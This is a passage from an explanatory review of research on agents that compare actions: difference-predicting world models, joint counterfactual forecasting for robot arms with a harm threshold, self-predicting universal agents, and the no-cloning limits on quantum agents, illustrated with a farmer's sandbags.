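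To train the model, Chen and colleagues copy a simulated world at one moment and run each copy forward with a different first action. Every copy gets the same random events and the same later actions, so whatever the copies share cancels in every comparison, not just on average. Suppose luck unrelated to the action shifts results with a standard deviation of 100, and the real difference between two actions has a standard deviation of 1. With shared luck, the variance of the measured difference is 1. With independent luck, it is 2 × 100² + 1 = 20,001, so measuring the average difference equally well would take about 20,000 times as many runs.

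Chen and colleagues tested the model on four simulated machines: a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm, a running cheetah and a walking figure. Between 5 and 24 numbers describe each machine's state. They added 64 more numbers that drift at random whatever the machine does, then mixed all the numbers together so that no learner could simply ignore the irrelevant ones. Each learner had to pick the best first action, out of three for the cart and five for the others, over 12 steps in which all later actions were random. The goals, which had not appeared in training, were random weightings of the machine's own numbers.

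Here is how often three of the learners picked the best action, on average over five training runs:

| | Quotient model | Model of the whole future | Model of values only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 99.98% | 25.2% | 99.0% | 33.3% |
| Arm | 95.5% | 26.0% | 85.3% | 20% |
| Cheetah | 64.1% | 26.9% | 61.2% | 20% |
| Walker | 31.3% | 29.9% | 26.7% | 20% |

The model of the whole future did little or no better than chance on the cart and the arm. Its errors in predicting what the actions would change were larger than those from predicting no change. The model of values did much better, but its training used 32 other goals, while the quotient model's training used none. On the walker, even the quotient model had larger errors than a prediction of no change, which Chen and colleagues treat as a failure.

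The test was very difficult for the model of the whole future because both it and the quotient model had to compress their predictions into eight numbers, while most of the variation in their observations came from the 64 random ones. With enough capacity, a learner could predict each future accurately and then subtract one from the other, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is good evidence that a learner with limited capacity should use it to predict differences, but not that forecasting whole futures is a bad idea in general.

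Chen and colleagues also list practical limits. Training requires a world that the learner can copy and restart, such as a simulator rather than a real river. The predictions hold only for the policy the agent will follow after its first action. The model handles only a short list of actions, and exact results require a goal that is a weighted sum of the outcomes it tracks. The insurance buyer whose utility is the logarithm of his wealth therefore couldn't rely on the model if it predicted only the average change in his wealth. The model also discards whatever the actions have in common, which an agent might need to notice unusual events or to plan when new actions become available.

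### Forecasting all the options together

A robot designed to avoid making things worse needs more than the average differences in outcome between its possible actions. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proposes a model for robot arms that forecasts the results of all the candidate actions jointly, so it covers both how often each action would succeed and how often one would succeed where another would fail.

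Suppose an arm pushes a red block, which hits a blue one. The model estimates the blocks' weight and friction, and any random disturbance, from how the blocks moved. It then keeps these estimates fixed and works out what would have happened if the arm had grasped the red block instead. It represents each action's effects as a graph of which objects act on which. In the graph for the grasp, the gripper still touches the red block, but the red block may no longer hit the blue one.

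Yang and colleagues use the joint forecast to limit harm. The robot switches from its current plan only if the new plan is better on average and the chance that it turns out worse than the current plan in the same circumstances is below some threshold. As in the example of the driver and her coffee, the baseline is what the agent would do if it decided against the change.

Separate forecasts aren't enough for this rule, as the farmer's sandbags show. Suppose she will use the bags only if the chance that they cause a flood is below 5 percent. Her barn's flood risk is 30 percent without bags and 10 percent with them, both in the version where bags never cause a flood and in the version where they cause one on 10 percent of nights. She should use them only in the first version. If she treated flooding with bags and flooding without them as independent, she would calculate in both versions a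 7 percent chance (0.1 × 0.7) that the bags cause a flood, when the actual chance is 0 in the first and 10 percent in the second.

Ordinary experience doesn't show which version is true, as Yang and colleagues prove for their own setting. They therefore assume that the weight, friction and disturbance would have been the same whichever action the arm took, and that their model's equations correctly describe how these produce the result. This is reasonable for blocks on a table, and in a simulator researchers can also check it by replaying the same moment with a different action. *WhatIf* describes such experiments but reports no results, so it is not yet known whether the model estimates the risk of harm accurately.

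The joint forecast is also useful after the robot acts. If the arm fails to separate the blocks, the model can search for an action that would have worked under the same conditions. If it finds one, the choice of action was to blame, and the robot can try the better action next time. Otherwise, the robot could not have succeeded in those conditions. Similarly, a farmer who finds water in her sandbagged barn may wonder whether another row of bags would have kept it out.

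### Agents that predict themselves

The agents described so far try out different actions in a model of the world, but the model doesn't predict which one they will take. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, has the same structure. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler programs, and updates these weights as it learns. Then it picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Its own decision-making is not part of any environment it considers.

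In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) put the agent inside its own model. Each hypothesis covers a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. An action can therefore be evidence about the rest of the universe. If another agent runs the same software, or has learned to solve the same problems in a similar way, the first agent's action is evidence of what the second will do.

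Meulemans and colleagues derive this expectation from the preference for simple hypotheses. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. Describing two unrelated agents takes 2,000 bits, while describing one agent and adding "and another just like it" might take 1,010. A universe with two copies therefore starts with 2⁹⁹⁰ times the weight of one with any particular unrelated pair. Because so many unrelated pairs are possible, the agent shouldn't assume that everyone it meets is a copy of itself. But it starts by giving real weight to the possibility that others resemble it, and experience can raise or lower that weight.

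Agents of this kind reason as evidential decision theorists do, so they cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, while an agent that treats its choice as separate from the world defects. Both kinds of agent may agree about the payoffs and know that they face a copy. So an observer who knows everything an agent wants and believes about the world may still be unable to predict its choice without knowing how it interprets "if I cooperate".

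The design also solves the problem of mutual prediction. If Ann is predicting Bob while Bob is predicting Ann, each needs a model that includes the other's model, and so on without end. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents can predict one another consistently if the true universe is among the hypotheses the agents consider, a condition called a grain of truth. The researchers meet this condition with a theoretical device called a reflective oracle, which extends the hypotheses to universes that contain other agents of the same kind. They also prove that such agents settle into policies that are each close to the best according to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.

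Self-prediction brings back two difficulties for evidential reasoners. Their forecasts can be undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem, and they can mistake a sign for an effect, as the farmer would if she left her bags in the shed because reaching for them is a sign of rain. Meulemans and colleagues have a good case for evidential reasoning where the correlation comes from agents that think alike, but it is weaker where the correlation comes from an outside cause such as the weather.

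### One copy for each option

Adlam and colleagues ask what an agent physically needs to compare options. In their account, an agent builds a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict the result of each available action, and reliably performs the best one. They argue that predicting these results requires a copy of the model for every option. The commuter needs one copy in which she walks and another in which she takes the bus.

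Copying is so easy for brains and ordinary computers that it hardly seems to be a requirement. In quantum physics it can be impossible. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a combination of the two, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly. Quantum processes are linear, so they act on each part of a combination separately, and the machine turns the combined state into:

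α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

Two true copies would instead be in the state:

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These are the same only if α or β is zero. So no machine can copy every possible state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Imperfect copies are possible. On a scale where a random guess scores 1/2 and a perfect copy scores 1, the best method scores 5/6 when it makes two copies, and its score falls towards 2/3 as it makes more.

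Even an agent supplied with perfect copies would have trouble with the third step. Adlam and colleagues describe an agent that wants to put a qubit into state |0⟩ and can either flip it or leave it alone. The agent tries each action on a spare copy and uses the results to decide what to do to the original. This works perfectly if the copies start in a definite |0⟩ or |1⟩. If they start in a combination of the two, the agent performs a blend of the two actions. In one example, the qubit would have passed a test for |0⟩ with a probability of 0.75 if the agent had left it alone, but deliberating reduced the probability to 0.625.

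Adlam and colleagues conclude that a purely quantum system can't be an agent. This doesn't rule out ordinary agents, even if everything is quantum underneath, because contact with their surroundings keeps large objects in the kinds of definite state that a machine can copy. Adlam and colleagues also use "copy" so broadly that looking up the same number for two calculations counts. In that sense, even the quotient model makes copies, because it uses the same description of the present for every action. The claim is then plausible, but it requires only that an agent can use the same information more than once. A model-free learner that has stored a value for each action needs even less, since it has no model of the world to copy.

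One of their test circuits suggests that an agent can sometimes manage with a single forecast. The circuit tries only the flip, using a spare qubit. If the result is |0⟩, it flips the original, and otherwise it leaves the original alone. Over 26 test states, with perfect spare copies, this circuit did exactly as well on average as one that tried both actions. When the qubit is definitely |0⟩ or |1⟩, one trial is enough because if flipping would give the wrong state, leaving the qubit alone must give the right one. The action forecast therefore determines the baseline forecast. The farmer needs both forecasts, because a 10 percent risk with sandbags is compatible with any risk without them.
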